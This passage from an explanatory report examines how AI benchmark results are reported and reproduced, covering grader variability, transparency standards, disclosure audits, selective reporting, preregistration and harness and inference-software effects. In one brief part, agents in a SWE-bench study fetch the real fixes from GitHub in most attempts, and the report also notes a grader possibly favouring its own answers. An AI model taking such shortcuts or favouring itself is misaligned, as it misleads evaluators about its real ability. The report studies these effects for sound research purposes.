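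Readers can also find errors without running anything. Suppose a developer reports a score of 83.5% on 100 questions, with three attempts at each and every attempt counted equally. That would be 250.5 correct answers out of 300, which is impossible. Someone who knew only the percentage would have no reason to suspect an error. A reader who sees both the prompt and the grading script may notice that the script looks for a letter from A to D, while the prompt never asks for one. One reason the AAIMES Network gives for sharing more is that other researchers can then find flaws in an evaluation and improve it.

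Such checks can show that a report is wrong but not that it is right, since a dishonest developer could invent figures that add up. But Popper thought that no test could establish a theory either. A check that a false report might fail is still a test, if a weak one, and a longer description usually gives the report more chances to fail. The third premise is therefore false as it stands. It does hold for the stronger checks, because a description alone doesn't give readers the questions, the code or the model.

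### One grader, ten times over

A September 2026 study of AI graders by Ayyagari, who works at Google, shows how much a complete set of instructions can do. Evaluators who use a language model as a grader try to make its grading consistent by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to 0. Ayyagari tested whether this is enough. Ten models each answered the prompts of three benchmarks once, and Ayyagari saved the answers so that only the grading could vary.

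Four models then graded the same answers ten times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main grader, and the others were three of Anthropic's Claude models. All four ran on Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the grader compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model and picks the better one. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer from 1 to 10. One of the Claude graders did not finish AlpacaEval 2.

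The main grader's verdicts differed between two runs in about 5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Its rankings were much steadier, because the differences mostly cancelled out over hundreds of prompts. On both benchmarks, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs, although two models in the middle swapped places in four of the ten AlpacaEval 2 runs. So anyone who repeated the grading with the published settings would probably get the same top models.

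| Grader | Verdicts that differed between two runs, Arena-Hard | Average mark on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 7.64 |

On Arena-Hard, each grader agreed with itself more than with most of the others. The main grader and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about eight of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Haiku 4.5 was almost perfectly repeatable, but its average mark on MT-Bench was 1.7 points lower than the main grader's for the same answers. An MT-Bench score therefore means little unless the reader knows which grader produced it.

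Ayyagari also named the likely winner in 15 pairs of models, based mostly on the makers' product tiers, the models' generations or public leaderboards. Twelve of these predictions held in all ten runs of the main grader, but only eight held in every run of every grader that marked the pair. In three of the other seven pairs, the graders disagreed about the winner. In two, they agreed overall, but at least one grader reversed the order in some runs. In the last two, every grader ranked the expected loser higher, so the prediction itself may have been wrong.

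One of the disputed orderings put Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only grader whose scores supported this ordering, while all three Claude graders ranked Qwen higher. Ayyagari says this is consistent with a grader favouring its own answers, but it could also be a side effect of the length limit cutting answers short.

The fall from 12 to eight somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because each added grader gives an ordering another chance to fail. If an ordering only has to win most of each grader's runs, ten of the 15 survive. The 15 were expectations that Ayyagari chose by hand, not published results, so their survival rate is weak evidence about published comparisons in general. The length limit cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers. Ayyagari also called the graders by product name and relied on the platform's version label, but the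 platform could change how it runs a model without changing that label. Because Ayyagari disclosed all these weaknesses, readers can weigh them without repeating the grading.

In the metrologists' terms, the main grader's top ranks were repeatable, but many of the finer orderings were not reproducible with a different instrument. If a report names the grader, its version, its instructions and its temperature, others can check the result for as long as they can use that grader. But they can check only that Gemini 2.5 Pro rates one model's answers above another's. Most readers want to know which model gives better answers, and more detail about the first grader can't settle that. Ayyagari recommends using at least two graders from different model families, or else limiting the claim to the grader named. The study did not compare the graders with human judges, so it does not show which of them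 was closest to the truth.

The 83-against-87 problem also appeared in these rankings. In the main grader's Arena-Hard ranking, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate statistically. Nearly all of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. Ayyagari calculated that removing all randomness from the graders would still have left five to seven of the nine pairs unresolved, depending on the grader.

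### When detail makes a result easier to test

An added detail makes a result more verifiable for a particular person if it gives them a step to carry out or something to compare, they have whatever else the check requires, and the check can catch the kind of error that worries them. Otherwise, the detail only makes the reported result more specific.

| Detail in the report | What an outsider can do with it | What else the outsider needs |
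|---|---|---|
| More decimal places | Compare them with the raw counts | The number of questions and attempts |
| The number of questions and attempts, and the scoring rule | Estimate the margin of error and check that the score is possible | Nothing |
| Exact prompts, settings and harness code | Run the test again or rebuild it | The questions and access to the same model |
| The grader's version and instructions | Repeat the grading or try another grader | The saved answers and access to a grader |
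| The saved answers | Re-score them and read them for mistakes | The answer key or marking criteria |
| A statement that experts reviewed the results | Nothing | The experts' criteria and marks |

Different details help catch different kinds of error. Saved answers look less like instructions than prompts and code do, but they are more useful for exposing a lenient grader. Several hundred more test questions would be more useful than either for checking whether a four-point lead is real.

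Whether readers can use a description to check a result also depends on their access to the model. A government institute with early access may be able to use a page of a system card as a test procedure, while a customer without access can only read it as a detailed assertion. Access can also end after publication. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro version as a grader, but the cloud platform retired the older one during the study. If someone had published scores from that older grader with its version, instructions and settings, the description would still be complete, but outsiders who relied on the platform could no longer follow it.

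## What published evaluation reports leave out

Outsiders can use an evaluation's prompts, grader version and saved answers only if somebody publishes them. Since 2025, several groups have written standards for what an evaluation report should contain. Researchers who have audited published reports against such standards have found that most include only a small part of that information.

### What the standards cover

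McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover the threat each test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, the elicitation (the prompts, tools and other techniques used to bring out a model's full ability), the scores, the human results to compare them with, and the developer's conclusions. Developers may show sensitive details to an independent body instead of publishing them.

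*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is more about the circumstances of an evaluation. On an audit card, evaluators state their expertise and background, what they tested and how, what access, time and computing power they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary sheet for each model, described in *EvalCards*. The sheet lists the kinds of input and the languages tested, along with the benchmark, metric and prompting method for every score. They also want developers to give readers a way to challenge claims and a timetable for replies. When they filled in a sheet for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, they had no metric to enter for six of its 11 capability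 scores.

The similarly named Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, come with a working database. The team based its list of fields on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run or use evaluations. It included only details likely to appear in published documents, because evaluators have mostly ignored earlier forms they had to fill in by hand.

The US government's guidance on automated benchmark tests is a draft. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a first version, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and the comment period ran until March 31. NAAIMES's own guide, published in July, builds on the American one and still linked to the January draft.

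| Standard | Helps outsiders repeat the test | Helps readers interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Model version, elicitation, number of questions and runs, grading method | The threat, human scores, results that would have changed the conclusion |
| Audit Cards | Procedure, access, time and computing power | Evaluators' background and pay, assumptions, limitations |
| EvalCards | Benchmark, metric, prompting method, languages | Outside risk assessments, a way to challenge claims |
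| Evaluation Cards | Temperature and output limit, plus the evaluation plan and run limits for agents | What the benchmark measures, its known limitations, who ran the test |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Practices for setting up and running a test | Practices for choosing a benchmark and analysing the results |

Reported details can help an outsider repeat a test, judge whether the score is good, or both. The temperature and output limit help only with repeating the test, human experts' results on the same questions help only with judging the score, and the grading method and question format help with both. A report can therefore give most of the details needed for one purpose and almost none for the other, and a single "transparency score" may hide which are missing.

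### The largest audit

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied their list to 101,955 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Because one benchmark can have several subsets and metrics, they counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric separately, for a total of 50,461. For an ordinary test, they checked whether the database recorded the temperature and the maximum output length, two settings an outsider would need to repeat the test. For a test of an agent (a model that takes actions with tools), they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

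Of the 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these details. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. All the agent results lacked both the plan and the run limits.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the database had results from both the developer and a third party. On average, the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries contained 0.0%.

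Readers also had little to compare a score with. Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than 5%. Only 7.2% of all the pairs with more than one reporter showed such a difference, probably because most of those pairs had no metric in common.

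The 96.5% could be too low, because the list of required details omits the random seed, the hardware and, for ordinary tests, even the prompt. An outsider might therefore be unable to repeat a result that has no gap by this measure. The figure could also be too high, because the database takes its results from leaderboards, volunteers and programs that convert the output of testing software. If a developer stated a temperature in a system card but nobody copied it into the database, it counts as a gap. This may partly explain the figure of exactly 0.0% for developers. Reuel and colleagues regard the gaps as a property of the public record and expect any database with the same sources to have them, but they acknowledge that results outside those sources probably differ.

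The disagreements between organisations are also uncertain. The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance. In the invented benchmark of 100 answers, where re-runs have a standard deviation of about three points, two honest runs would differ by more than five points about one time in five. Some of the disagreements may also come from comparing different tests or models. In a sample of 200, the team's software matched only 77.4% of benchmark names correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another 61.8%, but that name covers models of several sizes.

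Reuel and colleagues also measured how fully the database described each benchmark, and the median was 10.7% of 28 fields. The median is low mostly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a descriptive card in the database. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has a score, those with a card had 93% of the fields and the rest had 11%. The audit is strong evidence that people who rely on leaderboards and public databases can't repeat most of the results they find there, but it is weaker evidence about how often developers publish the settings elsewhere.

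### Smaller audits

Other researchers have read a few reports closely, which avoids the copying problem but makes the results depend on the readers' judgment. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not decide which score to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had also changed in the meantime.

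Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 well-known benchmark papers and their code repositories on five fields: the exact benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. Each field earned 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on static benchmarks, such as sets of mathematics questions, averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the test, and none fully identified the software environment. For the environment, Moghadasi and Ghaderi accepted only a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do, because maintainers can change an environment without changing its name. They also describe "silent subsetting", in which researchers run only part of a benchmark, usually to save money, but report the result as if they had run all of it.

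One auditor did the scoring in a single pass, and some decisions could reasonably have been different. The original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness because it describes a prompt but no tools or stopping rule, though a second auditor might have marked the field as not applicable. The harness field may also explain part of the gap between 0.38 and 0.66, since static tests hardly need a harness.

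*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines how developers of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, compare them with rivals. It covers a random sample of 40 of the 64 eligible technical reports. In 22, the developers had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. In eight, they had re-run the rival models under one setup, as Mistral did for its 7B model. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Two language models coded the reports separately, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that every quotation they relied on was in the source. No human had checked the coding, but the first two models agreed fairly well on these questions. The sample leaves out models with no linked paper, which are probably the least documented.

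Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by both developers and outside evaluators, against their audit card. The average was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2. Reports did best on the limits of their findings (1.30), what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how they tested it (1.15). They did much worse on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Four documents from Google DeepMind alone ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could earn full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers would still have trouble verifying whether the disclosures were accurate.

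In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) assessed three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which they had helped to write. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three resolved any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

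For 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least part of the required information. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of the elicitation, an example question, and a statement of what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The reports usually gave much less information about any single test. The best-described test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best-described test in the Gemini report met five of 19.

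Reed and colleagues also describe a case in which readers could have misread a score even though the developer had disclosed the relevant setting. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI disclosed that the models only had to pick one correct answer per question, but did not explain how this might affect the result. When SecureBio, which makes the test, later required both models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have cited it.

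Some omissions may reflect developers' priorities. In interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, developers indicated that they put off disclosures on topics such as labour and environmental impacts unless these would help with product adoption or compliance with a rule. That study did not cover capability tests, where a high score helps advertise a model but the settings behind it do not.

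### Changing methods on SWE-bench Verified

Developers sometimes disclose enough for readers to find a problem without running anything. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have described the methods behind many of their SWE-bench Verified scores, and readers who compare the descriptions can see that the methods kept changing.

| Model | Method the developer reported |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 problems, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
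| Claude 4 models | All 500 problems, no planning tool, reasoning turned off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same setup, averaged over five trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning turned on, averaged over 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over five trials |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 of the 500 problems, averaged over four trials |

OpenAI tested its later models on the same 477 problems until it stopped using the benchmark, so its scores are easier to compare with one another than with Anthropic's.

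Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging 25 trials instead of five makes a score less noisy but doesn't raise or lower it on average. Turning reasoning on or adding a tool changes what is being tested, and readers can't tell from the descriptions how much the score would have moved, though re-runs suggest that such settings can matter a great deal. Readers can calculate limits on the effect of leaving out problems. If a model solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 problems, its score on all 500 would be between 76.3% (if it failed the other 23) and 80.9% (if it solved them all), so a reader can't tell whether it beats a rival that scores 79% on the full set.

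Scoring rules changed on other benchmarks too. For AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took the majority answer from 64 attempts for its model o1 and from eight attempts for o3. It later dropped the voting and let GPT-5 use tools.

The disclosures help readers avoid a false comparison, but a correct one would require running the models again under the same method. The disclosures are still useful, because without them readers would see only the same benchmark name and a rising series of percentages. But most people see only the percentages, so the disclosures don't reach them.

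### Runs that nobody reports

Even a perfect description of a published run contains no information about unpublished runs. *Selective reporting* means publishing only the favourable results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI companies have tested several variants of a model to suit a benchmark and compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. They also cite reports that give dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards applied, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

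Suppose a developer runs the invented benchmark ten times and publishes only the best run. The model's true average is 60% and the standard deviation is about three points, so the best of ten runs will average between 64% and 65%. The developer can publish the prompt, the harness, the settings and all 100 saved answers, and everything in the report can be accurate. Outsiders who re-score the answers will get the published figure, but if they re-run the test they will probably get about 60%, a gap small enough to attribute to chance.

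A report can mislead through its choice of benchmarks even if outsiders can reproduce every score in it. Suppose a new model does better than its predecessor on ten benchmarks and worse on ten others, and the developer reports only the first ten. Outsiders could repeat those ten tests and confirm the scores without learning that the model did worse on the others. Anyone with access to the model could run the other ten if they thought to, but they couldn't test a variant that the developer had tried and discarded.

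NAAIMES advises evaluators who adjust prompts or grading between runs to document each version, including what they changed, why, and how the results changed. If they publish this log, readers can see how many attempts came before the final score. But the evaluators write the log themselves, so readers have to trust that it is complete.

### Registering a test in advance

Preregistration would make such omissions easier to spot. Researchers who preregister a study publish a dated plan before they run it. For a benchmark, the plan could name the model, the questions, the number of trials, the scoring rule and every score that the evaluators will report. Readers could then compare the report with the plan and see whether a benchmark was missing or the scoring rule had changed. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends preregistration because researchers who decide what to report before the study can't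 base that choice on the results. *Reproducibility* (2025) adds that preregistration separates predictions from explanations that researchers think of afterwards. It also notes that researchers find preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though they still recommend it.

Few AI evaluators preregister their evaluations. According to *Reproducibility*, the venues that publish AI research don't require it. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the field for a link to a preregistration is empty for every benchmark, although the database's sources would probably seldom include one. One STREAM criterion covers what results would have changed the developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered these conditions in advance. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined met it. Anthropic publishes a threshold for each benchmark, but it doesn't explain how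 results on several benchmarks would combine into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that companies which weigh all their evidence together may find it hard to specify beforehand what would change their conclusion. They suggest that developers publish an indicative list of worrying results, which they could revise later.

Preregistration also does little good if the researchers already know the results, so the date of the plan matters. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, has a registered plan and a list of deviations from it. The paper notes that the registration is dated earlier than the preprint. That shows the plan existed before publication, but doesn't by itself show that it existed before the researchers saw any data.

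*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee. *P-hacking* means trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant, and language models make this easy because researchers can keep changing the model or the prompt. The team first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models from four companies. On March 25, 2026, they registered their final method and rules for which future models would count. Six eligible models came out after that date. The team treated the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and the other five as exploratory follow-ups. They could not have chosen their method to suit any of the six, because none had been released when the team registered it.

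An outside evaluator could use the same design for a benchmark by registering a method for a company's next model before its release. A developer testing its own model can't give quite the same assurance, because it has early access to the model and could run the test privately before registering the plan.

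## Re-running an evaluation from its description

An outsider with the questions, access to the model and a written description of the test can try to reproduce the published score. The new score may still differ because of changes in the prompt, sampling settings, harness, budget, the machine the model works on, the company that serves the model or the software that runs it. A short description is often enough to reproduce question-and-answer tests, and outsiders sometimes manage without one. For tests of agents, they usually need the harness itself.

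### Questions and answers

OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond under different prompts and temperatures. Epoch AI found that repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. Developers' published scores for GPQA-Diamond also match those that independent evaluators get, even though the settings are seldom public.

"Match" is a loose standard here, because with only 198 questions, a two-point drop caused by the prompt would look like chance. Epoch AI's result suggests that the missing details affect scores on this test less than chance does, though they may still matter a little. The result applies to current reasoning models, and Epoch AI notes that the prompt used to have more effect.

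Results on simple tests don't always reproduce. In the database that Reuel and colleagues audited, one organisation reports 84.7% for GPT-5 on MATH-500 and another reports 98.9%. On 500 problems, chance would account for about three points of that gap. The organisations may have used different reasoning settings or graders, but the database rarely records the settings, so readers have little information to explain the difference.

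Ordinary users have this problem too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Twelve were about benchmarks, and in about half of those, users had trouble reproducing a published score. One user got 66.64 instead of the published 68.4. People rarely start a thread when a score reproduces, so these threads are little evidence of how often reproduction fails. Whether a gap of 1.8 points counts as a failure depends on the size of the test and the number of runs.

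### A six-point gap on 198 questions

Suppose a developer reports 80% on GPQA-Diamond and an outsider gets 74%. The gap is about 12 questions. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of 74% to 85% for the developer's score and 67% to 80% for the outsider's, so the two overlap. A better check is the margin of error for the difference:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/198 + 0.74 × 0.26/198) ≈ 0.083

Chance could easily produce a gap of up to 8.3 points, so the outsider can't conclude that the reproduction failed. But the result doesn't confirm the 80% score either, because a developer who had overstated it by five points would probably have passed the same check.

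The formula assumes each side drew its own 198 questions from a larger pool, but both used the same questions, and only the model's answers vary from run to run. If the model answers most questions the same way every time, its scores will vary less than the formula implies. The outsider can check this by running the test several times and measuring the spread of the scores. At this level of accuracy, the standard deviation of a single run is at most about three points, and the table assumes that worst case.

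| Runs the developer averaged | Runs the outsider averaged | Gap that chance would exceed only one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.3 points |
| 1 | 4 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 100 | 5.9 points |
| 4 | 4 | 4.2 points |
| 8 | 8 | 2.9 points |

If the developer ran the test once, the outsider needs about a hundred runs before a six-point gap counts as a discrepancy, and even then it only just does, because more runs by the outsider cannot average away the random variation in the developer's single run. Four runs on each side would be enough, and would detect a true six-point difference about four times in five. The number of runs is therefore among the most useful details a developer can report, since it affects whether anyone can show that the score was wrong. With a steadier model, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, one run each would be enough to call six points a discrepancy.

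Extra runs can show only whether the two setups give the same score on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions. If each side had used a separate set of questions of the same kind, each would have needed about 380, roughly twice as many as GPQA-Diamond has, for a six-point gap to exceed its margin of error.

### The harness

Epoch AI's 15-point harness effect on SWE-bench Verified was for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, and the effect for GPT-5 was up to 11 points. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a larger gap for DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model solved 33% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it with its own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a harness called Agentless. Chance would explain about six points of the gap. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools correctly, which ended the attempt. They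 add that developers tune their models for some harnesses more than others. Both figures may well be correct, since they come from different harnesses.

OpenAI has since dropped SWE-bench Verified over contamination, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Newer tests also show harness effects. On SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends instead, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *ShellBench* (2026) compares 11 models across five harnesses. In Claude Code, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its own average and Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its own.

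Most comparisons like these rest on a single run in each harness, so Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether changing the harness moves a score more than re-running the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness switched the outcome between pass and fail on 13% of tasks in the median case, and re-running the same harness also switched it on 13%. They also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks and ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons. In one round with a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but over two rounds the lead fell to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

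In some cases, though, the choice of harness changed scores substantially. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points on the larger set of tasks, probably because it stops when a response hits the length limit, while Claude Code prompts the model to continue. With the DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness likewise barely affected accuracy for two models, but one harness lowered a third model's accuracy by about six to seven points.

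These results are consistent with the larger gaps if most of those gaps come from a poor match between a model and its tools, or between a harness and the test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% when connected to the benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% when fully connected. A report that gave only the harness's name would describe both runs. An outsider who substitutes another good harness will often get within a few points of the published score, but can't know beforehand whether the model is one of the exceptions.

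### The budget and the machine

An agent with more tokens can try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on simulated computer networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An outsider who uses a tenth of the developer's token budget may therefore get a much lower score even if neither side made a mistake. If the developer reports only "a generous budget", the outsider can't tell whether a difference in budgets explains the gap.

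A token budget is easy to describe precisely. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives a limit of two million tokens newly read or written and 20 million re-read from a cache, and a model that passes either limit must submit its work so far. According to the page's change log, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, computing environments and token limits in February 2026 and re-tested the key models. Scores rose significantly, but because all three upgrades came at once, readers can't tell which one raised them.

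The environment is the machine the agent works on, including its operating system, installed software and network access. Some of its details hardly matter. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its systems, and calculates that leaving them out would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark's official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Network access matters far more. Agents in Liu and Han's early runs could use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub, where the problems came from, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model. A description can state this setting in one line.

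Other details would probably never occur to anyone writing a description. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests, two harnesses gave the agent one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its copy, and the grader then crashed.

### Who serves the model, and with what software

Epoch AI found several reasons why GPQA-Diamond scores for the same open model varied between the companies hosting it. Some companies returned empty or cut-off answers, some limited output more than they advertised, and some refused requests because they had received too many. The companies had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3.

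Even a complete description would not have prevented one of these failures. Epoch AI reached many of the companies through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other providers. For one of them, Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning effort setting was lost in forwarding, and gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An outsider who followed the instruction "high reasoning effort" would have sent the right setting, but the model would not have received it. The interface can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one.

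Providers run models on inference software, the program that loads the weights and produces the tokens. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models in five such programs and compared the results with those of a reference program. They kept the weights, prompt and hardware the same, set the temperature to 0, and repeated each test 12 times. On GPQA-Diamond, the best and worst programs differed by 3.5 to 8.6 points, depending on the model. By the formula for 198 questions, these gaps could all be due to chance. But most combinations of model and program gave exactly the same score in all 12 repeats, so the software must have caused most of the differences. These differences don't show that one program is better than another, and none was best for every model and benchmark.

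Pape and colleagues found their largest gap on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. They traced much of the gap to two hidden defaults. Ollama added a marker for the start of the text even when told to send the prompt unchanged, and it penalised the model for repeating words. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. A researcher who had recorded the prompt, temperature and model would have thought the description complete. Smaller differences remained after these corrections because the programs do their arithmetic in different orders and round differently.

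Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, tried to measure how much of the variation between frameworks comes from the software itself. They ran three small models in five frameworks on six benchmarks, with settings ranging from fully fixed to each framework's defaults. By default, for example, vLLM stops a response after 16 tokens, while Ollama sets no limit. With default settings, about 39% of the variation between frameworks came from the software itself. The other 61% came from random sampling and differing defaults, which evaluators can control by publishing and matching their settings.

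The 39% is only a rough split, as Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge, because the software and the settings may interact. It is also an average over three models whose results differed greatly. With fixed settings and no random sampling, the scores of Google's Gemma changed by one point or less on average, while those of Meta's Llama changed by more than five in Ollama. These models have about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and those in Pape and colleagues' tests have at most 30 billion, so the effect could differ for the largest models. Outsiders can't choose the inference software for a closed model.

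### Prose, code and containers

Some parts of an evaluation can be reproduced from a written description, without the original code. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), which introduces a benchmark on German constitutional court rulings, tested its own description by giving an AI agent the models' saved answers, the correct labels and the written scoring rules, but no scoring code or reported scores. The agent wrote its own program and got all 208 scores exactly right. This test covered only the scoring, and producing the answers again is harder. The public scoring program for *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, reproduces the mechanical scores exactly from the saved outputs, but the benchmark's creators say that nobody can regenerate the outputs exactly without a record of the run settings and a fixed software environment.

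A prose description could in principle cover a harness's every prompt, tool and retry rule, but the writer would have to notice each choice first. Most people would discover choices like OpenCode's handling of cut-off responses and the second copy of Node only after a score had gone wrong. Code includes these choices whether or not its author noticed them, and a container image, which is a packaged copy of the operating system, files and installed programs, records the machine's setup in the same way. Harnesses also change quickly. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular ones ship more than two releases a day, so "we used Claude Code" could refer to many different versions. Their own runs used more than a dozen releases of Claude Code, and they list the range. Because it is a closed product, outsiders can run a particular release but can't see all of its workings.

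In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) often could not reproduce published results even with the released code. Some leaderboard entries came from a different version of the code than the public one. They were converting more than 80 benchmarks to a common format so that any agent could take any of them. To check each conversion, they ran the same agent, model, prompt and settings on the original and the new version, normally three times each, and accepted the conversion if the averages agreed within their margins of error. Small differences in a prompt template, a container or a scoring script could move a score by several points. On SWE-bench Pro, only 97% of the benchmark's own reference solutions passed, because 15 were invalid and nine tasks ran out of time.

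With three runs on each side and the three-point spread from the GPQA-Diamond example, the check would miss many differences of less than about five points. But it compares two working programs under matched conditions, and when their results differ, Shi and colleagues can search both programs for the cause.

A container doesn't help when the model runs on somebody else's servers. In that case, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting and any version code the service returns. They also advise evaluators to repeat important tests and treat the results as specific to the date of testing, since the provider may change the system or withdraw the model.

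Outsiders can reproduce a developer's GPQA-Diamond score without being told much, so a longer description adds little for such tests. For agent evaluations, a longer written description seldom gives outsiders the means to reproduce the score. The case for more detailed reporting is strongest when the report includes the harness as code, with its version and container, because outsiders can run it.

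### The same setup or a different one

Re-running the developer's container repeats any bugs in it, so similar scores from teams with different prompts and harnesses would be better evidence of what the model can do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that evaluators judging a model test the same models in several harnesses and report how much the conclusions change. When the claim is about a product, meaning a model in one particular harness, it allows evaluators to treat the harness as part of what they are measuring.

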